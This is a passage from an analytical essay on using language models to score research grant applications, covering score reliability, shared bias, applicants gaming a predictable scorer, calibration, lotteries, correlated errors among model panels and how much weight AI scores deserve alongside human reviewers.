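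The highest rates, which were for fit with the call, may overstate the model's ability. The researchers planted those flaws in the funder's call document rather than in the proposal, and the model had probably seen many similar calls in training.

The overall figure of 21 per cent is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't give the damaged proposals to human reviewers for comparison. A busy professor might also overlook a missing linking word or not bother to mention it. The study covers only six proposals and one fairly small model. The pattern of misses is more informative than the total. If the misses were random, running the model again would catch many of them, but repeated runs won't catch a flaw that the model never detects.

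The study also measured how reliable the scores were across runs. Reliability was 0.14 when the model read whole proposals, 0.11 for the council and 0.50 when the model worked by section. The council processed about seven times as much text as the simplest set-up and was no more reliable. (Combining models from different companies is another matter, since they may make different mistakes.)

Reviewing by section made the model both more consistent and better at finding flaws, so the two can improve together. But the section-by-section reviews still missed 85 per cent of the clarity flaws, and their scores were about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale than those from the other set-ups. A funder that changed its set-up halfway through a call would judge later applications by a different standard from earlier ones, even if each set-up were consistent.

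### One bias across a whole programme

Human errors are more scattered. One reviewer distrusts interviews as evidence and another thinks every budget is too high, so their quirks hurt different applicants. In the example, the three unbiased reviewers have a 28 per cent chance of rejecting the deserving small-language proposal. If it goes to three new reviewers the next year, the chance that both panels reject it is 8 per cent. The model would almost certainly reject it both times, and so would any other funder that used the same model in the same way.

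If the programme uses the model for every application, everyone who works on small languages faces the same deduction, and those languages stay poorly studied.

Scattered errors also let a funder find out that it was wrong. When reviewers disagree, some unfashionable projects get money, and a few succeed and change people's minds. If a funder relied on a perfectly consistent model that was biased strongly enough against such projects, it would fund none of them and have no results to learn from.

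The best reply is that a consistent bias is easier to find and correct than a scattered one. Sunstein (2023) argues in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* that algorithms can help identify biases, perhaps including some nobody has named before. A funder could give a model a thousand pairs of proposals that differ only in the language under study, a test no human panel would agree to. If the model scored the version about one language 0.6 points lower every time, the funder could correct for it.

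This is an advantage, but only for biases that somebody thinks to test for. Sunstein himself accepted in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs or the outcomes they predict reflect it. Mills agrees with much of Sunstein's theory in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023) but thinks it needs more attention to empirical and technical problems. One such problem in grant review is that proposals differ in thousands of ways. A funder might check for bias by sex, career stage and university and still miss a bias against small languages.

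### Writing for a predictable scorer

Applicants will try to exploit a consistent model. Thelwall and colleagues warn that they may start writing for AI instead of for experts. If the funder uses an open-weight model, an applicant can download it, score a draft, change a paragraph and score it again, which they can't do with a panel.

The more consistent a model's scores are, the more easily applicants can game it by testing changes to their drafts. If a change would raise a draft's score by 0.3 points and the model's random errors are 0.1 points, one run of each version is usually enough to see the gain. With errors of 0.9 points, an applicant would need 81 runs of each version for the same confidence. That is still easy for anyone with a suitable computer, so noise offers little protection. Once applicants have tuned their drafts this way, a high score may reflect how well they tuned them.

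*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI is already changing what applicants write. The study covers about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large US universities and about 131,000 public awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH. It estimates how much of each abstract AI wrote or revised by comparing the abstract's vocabulary with that of pre-ChatGPT abstracts and AI-rewritten versions of them. It then measures how closely each abstract resembles those the same agency funded the year before.

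Award abstracts with more signs of AI use were more similar to the previous year's awards. On a distinctiveness ranking from 0 to 100, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use lowered an award's position by about 5 points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. The researchers compared abstracts by the same scientist, so the result doesn't simply mean that conventional scientists use more AI.

Proposals with high AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded at the NIH, but the researchers found no significant link at the NSF. The two agencies fund different subjects, but Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the difference remained when the team looked only at biomedical research.

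The study is about the use of AI in writing proposals. Qian says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that, to the team's knowledge, both agencies rely on human reviewers, so the results can't show that AI reviewers prefer familiar ideas. The results also can't fully separate ideas from wording. If a scientist asks a chatbot to polish an abstract, it may sound more like last year's winners even though the idea is original and hasn't changed. Scientists may also use AI more often for routine projects than for unusual ones.

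Even so, the findings are a reason for funders to be careful. If applicants' tools make proposals more like past awards, and a funder checks its own model by how well it reproduces past awards, both will favour research like that already funded. The model's scores could then become more consistent and agree better with earlier decisions while the range of research narrows.

### What consistency earns

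Consistency still matters, because it limits how accurate a score can be. In standard test theory, the correlation between a score and true merit cannot be higher than the square root of the score's reliability. In Thorne and colleagues' study, a single reading of a whole proposal had a reliability of 0.14, which limits the correlation to 0.37. Averaging *n* runs raises a reliability of *r* to *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), so ten runs would raise the reliability to 0.62 and the limit to 0.79. Because extra runs cost so little, no funder should rely on a single run of a model this noisy.

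The UK study suggests that the benefit of averaging more runs soon levels off. The best model's correlation with the reviewers' average was about 0.24 with five runs and 0.26 with ten. If that whole gain came from averaging out noise, the same formula implies that even an unlimited number of runs would raise the correlation to only about 0.29. Most of the remaining gap must come from noise in the reviewers' own scores and from lasting differences between the model's judgements and theirs, which a more consistent model wouldn't remove.

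Funders should therefore measure consistency first, because it is easy to check and a score that changes with every run isn't worth much further study. If a model passes, they should test its accuracy on each type of proposal before giving its assessments any weight in the decision.

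## What does a numerical score add to an assessment?

Most trials ask the model for a score as well as written comments, because a funder with hundreds of applications has to rank them, which comments alone don't let it do. People also find a score persuasive in a way that comments aren't, for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that distrust from outsiders often leads institutions to use numbers. Members of a close-knit group can rely on each other's informal judgement, but an official who answers to strangers has to show that a decision wasn't favouritism or whim. A figure reached by fixed rules seems to show this. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance".

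One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which didn't want government competition, sent people to the hearings to challenge the figures. They made the Corps explain how it had predicted freight traffic and what interest rates it had assumed. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency each measured the benefits of a large dam by its own method and got contradictory results. The dispute lasted more than a decade and pushed the government towards a single method for all its agencies.

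The companies lost most of these disputes, but they could argue their case because the Corps had expressed its reasoning in figures that others could check.

Grant funders are in a similar position. Rejected applicants suspect favouritism, governments want value for money, and a machine's score seems as impersonal as the Corps' cost-benefit ratios. But the score gives an applicant much less to challenge. An opponent of a Corps project can dispute the freight forecast without disputing the rest of the ratio. A language model that gives a proposal 4.7 produces the number in the same way as any other word, without adding anything up, and the reasons it writes alongside may not be what led to the number.

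### How far a number sways a choice

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In most of them, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which respect to present as a number and which to present in words or a picture.

In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to rise through the ranks and the other to stay with the company.

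| What participants saw as a number | Share who chose the engineer more likely to rise |
|---|---|
| Chance of rising only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |

The researchers told participants what number each phrase stood for, such as 95 per cent for "almost certain", so every group had the same information. Choices did not differ significantly between the groups given only numbers and only words, but mixing the two formats did shift them.

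In another experiment, which resembles a funding decision, participants chose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. When the benefit was shown as a number, 84 per cent chose the more beneficial park, compared with 75 per cent when the efficiency was shown as a number. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced easy numbers such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68, which suggests that people rely on numbers because they are easy to compare. Across the eight main experiments, the shift ranged from 9 to 30 percentage points when the numbers were easy to read.

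Paying people to choose well did not remove the effect. In one experiment, participants hired someone and earned a bonus based on that person's quiz results. They earned 6 per cent less when only the less relevant of two test scores appeared as a number.

None of these participants was on a grant panel, and panellists have more time, more information and colleagues who may object. But the effect was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, as most scientists presumably do, and actual skill with numbers did not clearly reduce it.

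Human reviewers give scores too, so a panel won't necessarily favour the AI's score over theirs. But the panel may give too little weight to anything nobody has scored, such as the balance of topics across a programme or a reviewer's remark that an idea is odd but brilliant. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports the researchers' advice to stress the size of whatever can't be quantified. The promotion experiment suggests another remedy, which is to present everything in the same form.

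### What numbers are good for

Written comments can leave a reviewer's standard unclear, so they aren't necessarily more useful to a funder than a score. On UKRI's six-point scale, a proposal scored 5 has "very minor weaknesses" and one scored 4 has "minor weaknesses". A reviewer who writes "a strong plan with a few small problems" could mean either, and two reviewers who write the same thing may disagree about whether to fund the project.

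When two reviewers score the same proposal, the funder can see where they disagree. If one reviewer's scores average a point below everyone else's, the funder can adjust them. An auditor can recompute the ranking, and five years later the funder can check whether projects that scored 5 did better than those that scored 4. Testing for bias against small languages also requires scores, because the test subtracts one score from another.

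Professionals who ask the public to trust their judgement don't always deserve it. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Porter's book, recounts how Victorian accountants and actuaries fought off standard accounts for insurance firms by arguing that too much openness would alarm people unnecessarily, although the industry had already had serious scandals. Ravetz is also wary of numbers, and warns that when an analysis hides the uncertainty in its inputs, its outputs become meaningless.

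### What a score of 4.70 means

Thelwall and colleagues gave their models UKRI's definitions of the whole numbers from 1 to 6 and asked them to use fractions if necessary. In one engineering call, the best model's scores averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29, while the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82. The model's scores varied less partly because each was an average of ten answers. If they followed a bell curve, about five in six applications scored between 4 ("very good") and 5 ("excellent"), where UKRI's scale defines no scores. A panellist who saw only "4.70" would probably think the model rated the proposal highly, when that score was average for the call.

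Some models' scores barely vary with quality. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open-weight models review 165 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to a group of clear rejections and 6.8 to a group of clear acceptances. When the models read only the text, they gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10.

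A model's scores are calibrated if the applications it scores at 5 would, on average, also get a 5 from the funder's experts. Calibration varies between models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of ICLR papers from 2025. On average, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored the papers 1.81 points higher than the humans did, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points lower. If a funder switched from Llama to GPT-5.4, its scores could fall by more than two points with no change in the applications. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), Google's Gemini rated rejected papers significantly higher than humans had, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

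It is easy to make an AI's average score match the experts' average, so a match is little evidence that its individual scores are accurate. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had one model rate 7,083 ICLR papers under ten sets of instructions. Telling it to be selective, and to choose the lower rating when undecided, cut its average overestimate from 1.46 points to 0.20, but its rank correlation with the reviewers rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. When the researchers also described past scores and told the model to lower its first rating, usually by about a point, its average came within about 0.05 points of the reviewers'. But the correlation fell to 0.321, so the ratings with the most accurate average ranked the papers less accurately.

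Scores can also be accurate on average but wrong in particular subjects. Qin and colleagues found that differences between subject areas remained after they corrected the scores' overall average and spread.

### Two proposals 0.05 apart

Suppose that in the engineering call proposal F scores 4.75, proposal G scores 4.70, and the funder can afford one more grant. The gap looks unconvincing, so an official rescales the scores to match the reviewers' average and spread:

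Rescaled score = 4.37 + (0.82 ÷ 0.29) × (score − 4.70)

The official then converts the result to marks out of 100, where 1 on UKRI's scale becomes 0 and 6 becomes 100.

| Scale | F | G | Gap | Typical error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own scores | 4.75 | 4.70 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Matched to the reviewers | 4.51 | 4.37 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Out of 100 | 70.2 | 67.4 | 2.8 | 10 |

Rescaling scores is legitimate and never changes their order. But it multiplies the error by the same factor as the gap between scores, so a lead of nearly three marks after rescaling is no better evidence than the original lead of 0.05 points.

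The errors in the table are estimates from the published spreads. Each score is the average of two sets, one from long instructions (standard deviation 0.29) and one from short instructions (0.34). If the two sets' errors are independent, the variance of the error in the combined score is the mean of the two variances minus the variance of the combined scores:

(0.29² + 0.34²)/2 − 0.29² ≈ 0.016

The square root gives a typical error of about 0.13 points for one application and about 0.18 for the gap between two. Because the published figures are rounded, the 0.13 could be anything from 0.10 to 0.15. With errors this large, a new set of answers to reworded instructions would put G ahead of F a little over 40 per cent of the time.

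The stretched gap of 0.14 points also overstates how much reviewers would prefer F. The model's correlation with the reviewers' average was only about 0.26, so the best prediction is that they would prefer F by about a quarter of that gap, or 0.04 points.

A funder can measure an AI model's error against its own experts with conformal prediction, which *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) apply to AI ratings. The funder takes, say, 99 past applications, records the gap between the model's score and the experts' score on each, and finds the 90th-smallest gap. If a new application comes from the same sort of pool, the experts' score will fall within that distance of the model's at least 90 per cent of the time.

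These ranges can be very wide. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which tested models that judge images and text on a scale from 1 to 5, one of the best methods gave ranges about three points wide. Some methods gave every item a range of 1 to 5, which is certain to include the right score but adds no information. If scores follow a bell curve, the UK correlation of 0.26 means that knowing the model's score narrows the range for the reviewers' score by only about 3 per cent.

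Asking the model for its confidence won't provide the range. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reported higher confidence than human reviewers did. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-written reviews seemed to give every paper the same confidence score.

### Bands, ranges and lotteries

Before using scores to rank applications, a funder should state what the scale means, which model and instructions produced the scores, and the average and spread of all scores in the call. It should also give an error range based on its own past applications and checked separately for each main subject, and decide in advance how large a difference between two scores must be to count. A funder that can't do this can still read the model's comments, but it shouldn't use the scores to rank applications.

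If the funder ignores any gap that noise alone would exceed one time in ten, the minimum gap in the engineering call is about 0.29 points, and roughly half of all pairs of applications would be closer than that. Chang and colleagues found that people still favoured the quantified attribute when they saw a range instead of a single figure. Printing the error range beside the score may therefore not be enough to make panellists ignore such gaps, so the funder needs a rule for handling near-ties.

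A funder could replace the scores with bands, like UKRI's three tiers. This removes meaningless differences within a band, but applications F and G may fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and then the 0.05-point difference between them would matter even more than in a ranking.

Treating close scores as ties avoids fixed boundaries but can't produce a ranking. If scores must differ by at least 0.29 to count as different, 4.9 ties with 4.7 and 4.7 ties with 4.5, but 4.9 counts as higher than 4.5. Checking whether each application's error range includes the funding line is more practical.

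Suppose a funder used only the model's scores for the 524 applications in the engineering call and could fund 105. If the scores followed a bell curve, the funding line would be at about 4.94, and noise alone would give each score a 90 per cent range of about 0.21 points either way. About 32 applications would be clearly above the line, and about 203 would have ranges that include it. The funder could give the remaining 73 grants to the highest scorers among those 203, or hold a lottery that gives each of them a 36 per cent chance.

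Thelwall and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI scores could replace random selection where funders now use it, since even weak agreement with experts is better than chance. The argument is fair across a whole funding call, but in choosing between F and G, the model would pick the reviewers' favourite only about 51 per cent of the time.

The lottery offers more than that one percentage point in return. If a bias against small languages turned a deserved 5.0 into a 4.8, a strict ranking would reject the proposal, while the lottery would give it the same 36 per cent chance as proposals with similar scores. Applicants would also gain less by adjusting their drafts to raise their scores by a few hundredths of a point.

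The lottery has a boundary too, but an applicant who falls just short of entering it loses a 36 per cent chance of a grant instead of a certain one. If the funder can afford more expert reviews, it should get them for the applications near the line before it draws lots, because another review, unlike a draw, adds information about merit.

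## Does agreement among several models count as confirmation?

A funder that can't afford another expert review of a close case may ask more models instead, since running five costs little more than running one. If models from five companies all preferred proposal F to proposal G, their agreement would be much better evidence than one model's preference if the models made their mistakes independently.

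### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter must be right more often than chance, and the voters must be independent, so that one voter's mistake makes the others no more or less likely to be mistaken. If both conditions hold, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and a very large group's majority is almost certain to be.

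The best model in the UK study picked the reviewers' favourite of two applications about 60 per cent of the time. If the favourite counts as the right answer, three such models with independent errors would all be right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6³), and exactly two would be right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority would therefore be right 64.8 per cent of the time.

| Independent voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
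|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows what happens when the first condition fails. If the models tend to misjudge a certain kind of proposal, such as one about a small language, adding models makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If F and G start out equally likely to be better, each vote for F from a voter who is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds on F by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five independent votes for F give odds of 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88 per cent. But if the five models are copies of one another, they will always agree, and the probability stays at 60 per cent.

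### Why models make the same mistakes

Real models fall somewhere between copies and independent voters. Their developers train them on much of the same text and tune them in similar ways. A funder adds to the overlap when it gives every model the same instructions and the same part of the application. The six models in the UK study were given only the vision and approach sections. If an applicant had asked for an absurd budget elsewhere in the application, all six would have overrated the proposal, however different they were.

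Researchers look for this overlap in the models' mistakes, because counting how often the models agree doesn't reveal it. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time and make errors independently will both be right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent of the time, so they will agree on 82 per cent of questions by chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guesses would have matched a third of the time. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten answers per question, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses. Some of the excess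 is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. This is awkward for a funder, which would want the best models on its panel.

The same study includes a test closer to grant review. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the models' shared error, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

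Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When the employers used a variety of models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, which was the same at every employer. Still, a researcher who takes a rejected proposal to a second funder may not get an independent assessment, even if that funder uses another company's model.

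In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and harder questions explained little of this pattern.

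They also had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a small Alibaba model's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). If an applicant's chatbot puts a plausible mistake into a proposal, several of the funder's models might accept it because they tend to make similar mistakes.

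### How many votes is a panel of models worth?

Researchers have since tried to express this overlap as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrowed a formula from survey sampling:

Effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 independent votes.

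The panel of nine judges was 72.0 per cent accurate, and its best single member was 71.8 per cent accurate. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been about 94 per cent accurate. On two further sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the first 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

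The sentences came from a collection chosen because people disagree about them, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. The obvious remedies did little. Rewording the instructions made no difference, and asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Using only the best model from each company produced a panel worth 1.9 votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

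Kohli's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. The models correctly picked the better of two answers in 91 to 93 per cent of 400 cases. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. On 300 cases from another collection, the models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 per cent of the time.

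Older and weaker models made different mistakes from the newest ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8 on the first collection. Its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves. On the second collection, the mixed panel did best of all. A funder therefore can't choose a panel by independence alone, because a model's answers can differ from the others' just because it makes more mistakes.

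None of these tests involved grant applications, and most had answers that the researchers could treat as correct. The correlations may be higher or lower when models score proposals.

### What averaging adds in the Swedish case

We can do a similar calculation for grants using the Swedish fellowship study, in which Sandström and Thelwall found that the models' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other on average, but at only 0.22 with the experts' scores.

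To see what averaging *k* models would achieve, put every set of scores on a scale with a variance of 1. Let *r* be each model's correlation with the experts and *ρ* the correlation between any two models. The models' total score has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρ*, and its covariance with the experts' scores is *kr*. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives:

Correlation of the average with the experts = *r*√(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

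The fraction is the same as in Kohli's formula, except that *ρ* is a correlation between scores instead of errors. The formula assumes that the models are equally good and equally similar, and it is only approximate for rank correlations. The table shows the formula's results when each model has a correlation of 0.22 with the experts.

| Number of models | Models correlate at 0.1 | Models correlate at 0.34 | Models correlate at 0.8 |
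|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

When models are equally accurate individually, the more closely they agree, the less a funder gains by adding another. A panel whose models correlate at 0.8 would offer almost no improvement over a single model, even though it would look the most convincing because its members would nearly always give similar rankings.

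The formula fits the Swedish results well. Sandström and Thelwall averaged eleven sets of scores, six from models that read the summaries and five from models that also read the full texts. They report that the average agreed with the experts 56 per cent as well as the expert panels agreed with each other. That works out at about 0.35, which is also what the formula gives for eleven sets. This is well above a typical model's 0.22, but the best single model reached 0.33, so averaging mostly helps a funder that doesn't know which of its models is best.

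We can also estimate how much of the models' agreement reflects merit. The expert panels correlated with each other at 0.62. If that was entirely due to merit, a panel's scores correlated with merit at √0.62, or about 0.79. A typical model correlated with a panel at 0.22, so its correlation with merit would be 0.22/0.79, or 0.28. Two models that had only merit in common would correlate at 0.28², or about 0.08. They actually correlated at 0.34, so about three-quarters of their agreement came from something the experts' scores didn't reflect.

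The 0.62 is uncertain, so the true share could be anywhere from a little over half to about four-fifths. The calculation also doesn't show what the models had in common. They might all have rated polished prose or popular methods more highly. They might even have picked up some kind of merit that the experts missed, though a funder would need other evidence before assuming so.

### When agreement is evidence

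Agreement means more when the assessors have read different material. Suppose one model reads only the research plan and another reads only the budget, and both conclude that the project has too few staff. A misleading sentence in the plan can't explain their agreement, as it might if both had read the whole application. When one model plays several reviewers, the evidence and the model stay the same, and the simulated council that worked this way was no more reliable than a single reading.

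A funder can also test how far its models' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this on a small set of cases with trusted answers, and their own methods needed about 100 such cases. Grant applications rarely have trusted answers about merit, but a funder can plant flaws in old applications. Suppose two models each catch 21 per cent of the flaws, the rate in the experiment on engineering proposals. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 62 per cent or so of the flaws (0.79²). If both miss the same 75 per cent, the models tend to fail on the same flaws, and the second model's approval of a proposal adds little to the first's.

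Past expert scores can stand in for trusted answers, but they are less reliable. As in the résumé study, an unusually harsh or generous reviewer would make all the models appear wrong on the same applications, and the funder would overestimate how much their errors overlap.

When the funder analyses the results, it should also treat each application as one observation. If five models score 100 applications, the sample size is 100, not 500. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each case once.

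A low average overlap can hide a serious problem. Hossain and colleagues created one by reversing the correct answers in cases where a group of biased judges already favoured the wrong side. When they had done this to 20 per cent of the cases, the correlation between the judges' votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's apparent value had risen from 3.4 votes to 6.0. Yet only 79 per cent of the decisions with the strongest support were right. The test was artificial, but something similar could happen in a funding call if several models undervalued small-language proposals and agreed on little else. The funder needs to check the overlap separately for the kinds of proposal it worries about.

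### Sending disagreements to people

If one model classifies a proposal as meeting the call's requirements and another classifies it as not meeting them, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement therefore reveals an error even between models too similar for their agreement to be informative.

In Kohli's first test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs of sentences and right on 90.9 per cent of them. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time. These figures imply that a person who checked only the disputed pairs, 68 per cent of the total, would have seen about 90 per cent of the majority's errors. A random selection of the same size would have included about 68 per cent of the errors.

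About 29 errors would have remained among the unanimous cases, or 9.1 per cent of them. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02 per cent would be wrong if the judges were independent. A funder that sends disagreements to people should therefore also send them a random sample of the unanimous cases. This matters more as models become more alike, because they will disagree less often without necessarily making fewer mistakes.

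Models can disagree on a grant score without any of them being wrong, since they, like reviewers, may weigh the criteria differently. A person should settle these disagreements too. The funder should look more closely at a proposal when models disagree, but not count the disagreement against it, since unusual proposals may well divide the models more often.

Disagreement between the models and the human reviewers can be useful in the same way. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using AI scores to find outliers where all the reviewers might be wrong. Sandström and Thelwall similarly propose checking for "unlucky" applications that happened to get several harsh reviewers. A high AI score for such a proposal wouldn't show that the reviewers were mistaken, but it would give the funder a reason to ask for one more review.

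### Aren't human panels dependent too?

Human reviewers read the same journals, trained in the same departments and often share the same prejudices, as the Swedish reviewers did against women. Panellists are even less independent, because they read the same reviews before they score. A funder that doesn't count five similar models as five independent votes shouldn't count five such panellists that way either.

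Kohli estimates that people are more independent than models. On the three sets of sentences, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favors the people, because their own majority defined the right answer and because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from everyone's pooled answers, which removes any habits that particular people share. The people were also labelling sentences rather than judging research, so it is still unknown how independent grant reviewers are by comparison.

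Human panels do fall short of Condorcet's conditions, but that doesn't justify relying on a panel of models. Having people score alone before they see anyone else's view easily fixes part of the problem with human panels. The models in these studies already worked alone, and their errors still overlapped. A funder can also replace its reviewers the following year with people from another country or a rival school of thought. Switching to another company's model is a much smaller change, judging by the errors that models from different companies share.

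Under the earlier assumptions, a funder that already has three human reviews would gain more accuracy from a fourth reviewer than from two models. The average of three UK reviewers correlates with true merit at about 0.70, and a fourth reviewer would raise this to about 0.75. Adding the best UK model instead, with the same weight as each reviewer, would raise it to about 0.72 if the model's errors were independent of the reviewers'. Adding a second model of the same quality, correlated with the first at the Swedish figure of 0.34, would raise it only to about 0.73.

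## How much weight should an AI assessment get at each stage?

A funder that adds an AI score to its reviewers' scores can use the UK study's averages as a rough guide to how much the AI score should count. The reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 with one another, and the best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with the reviewers'.

Suppose the funder has one review of an application and wants to predict the score another reviewer would give it. Linear regression finds the weights that make the best prediction. With every set of scores on a scale with a variance of 1, the weights are:

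Reviewer: (0.24 − 0.19 × 0.19)/(1 − 0.19²) ≈ 0.21

AI: (0.19 − 0.19 × 0.24)/(1 − 0.19²) ≈ 0.15

The subtraction in each line removes the overlap between the two scores. The combined prediction correlates with the other reviewer's score at √(0.21 × 0.24 + 0.15 × 0.19), or about 0.28. The same method gives the rest of the table, which is approximate because the published figures are rank correlations.

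| Scores the funder has | Correlation with another reviewer's score |
|---|---|
| AI only | 0.19 |
| One reviewer | 0.24 |
| One reviewer and AI | 0.28 |
| Two reviewers | 0.30 |
| Two reviewers and AI | 0.33 |
| Three reviewers | 0.34 |
| Three reviewers and AI | 0.36 |

On these figures, the AI score should count about 70 per cent as much as one reviewer's score, however many reviewers there are. With three reviewers, it would make up about 19 per cent of the total weight.

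The funder has to put the scores on the same scale before it applies these weights. In the UK engineering call, the reviewers' scores were nearly three times as spread out as the AI's, so averaging one reviewer's raw score with the AI's would give the AI about a third of the reviewer's influence.

The weights show how to combine scores, but not who may make the decision. They come from predicting another reviewer's opinion, so a bias common to the AI's and reviewers' scores would increase the AI's weight. An applicant's university might get a positive weight in such a regression, but a funder could have good reasons to leave it out. The calculation also assumes that reviewers' scores can outweigh a bad AI score.

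### Triage before anyone has scored

At triage, no reviewer has scored the application yet, so an AI score that deserves 19 per cent of the weight alongside three reviewers' scores carries all the weight when it is used to reject an application.

The damage from triage depends heavily on how many applications it rejects. Suppose that without triage, three reviewers would score every application and the funder would support the top tenth. The next table shows the estimated share of those winners that triage would remove, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The estimates use a correlation of 0.26 between the best UK model's scores and the reviewers' average, and 0.34 for one extra human reviewer.

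| Share of applications rejected | Winners lost: random triage | Winners lost: UK model | Winners lost: one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 25% | 25% | 12% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% | 27% |

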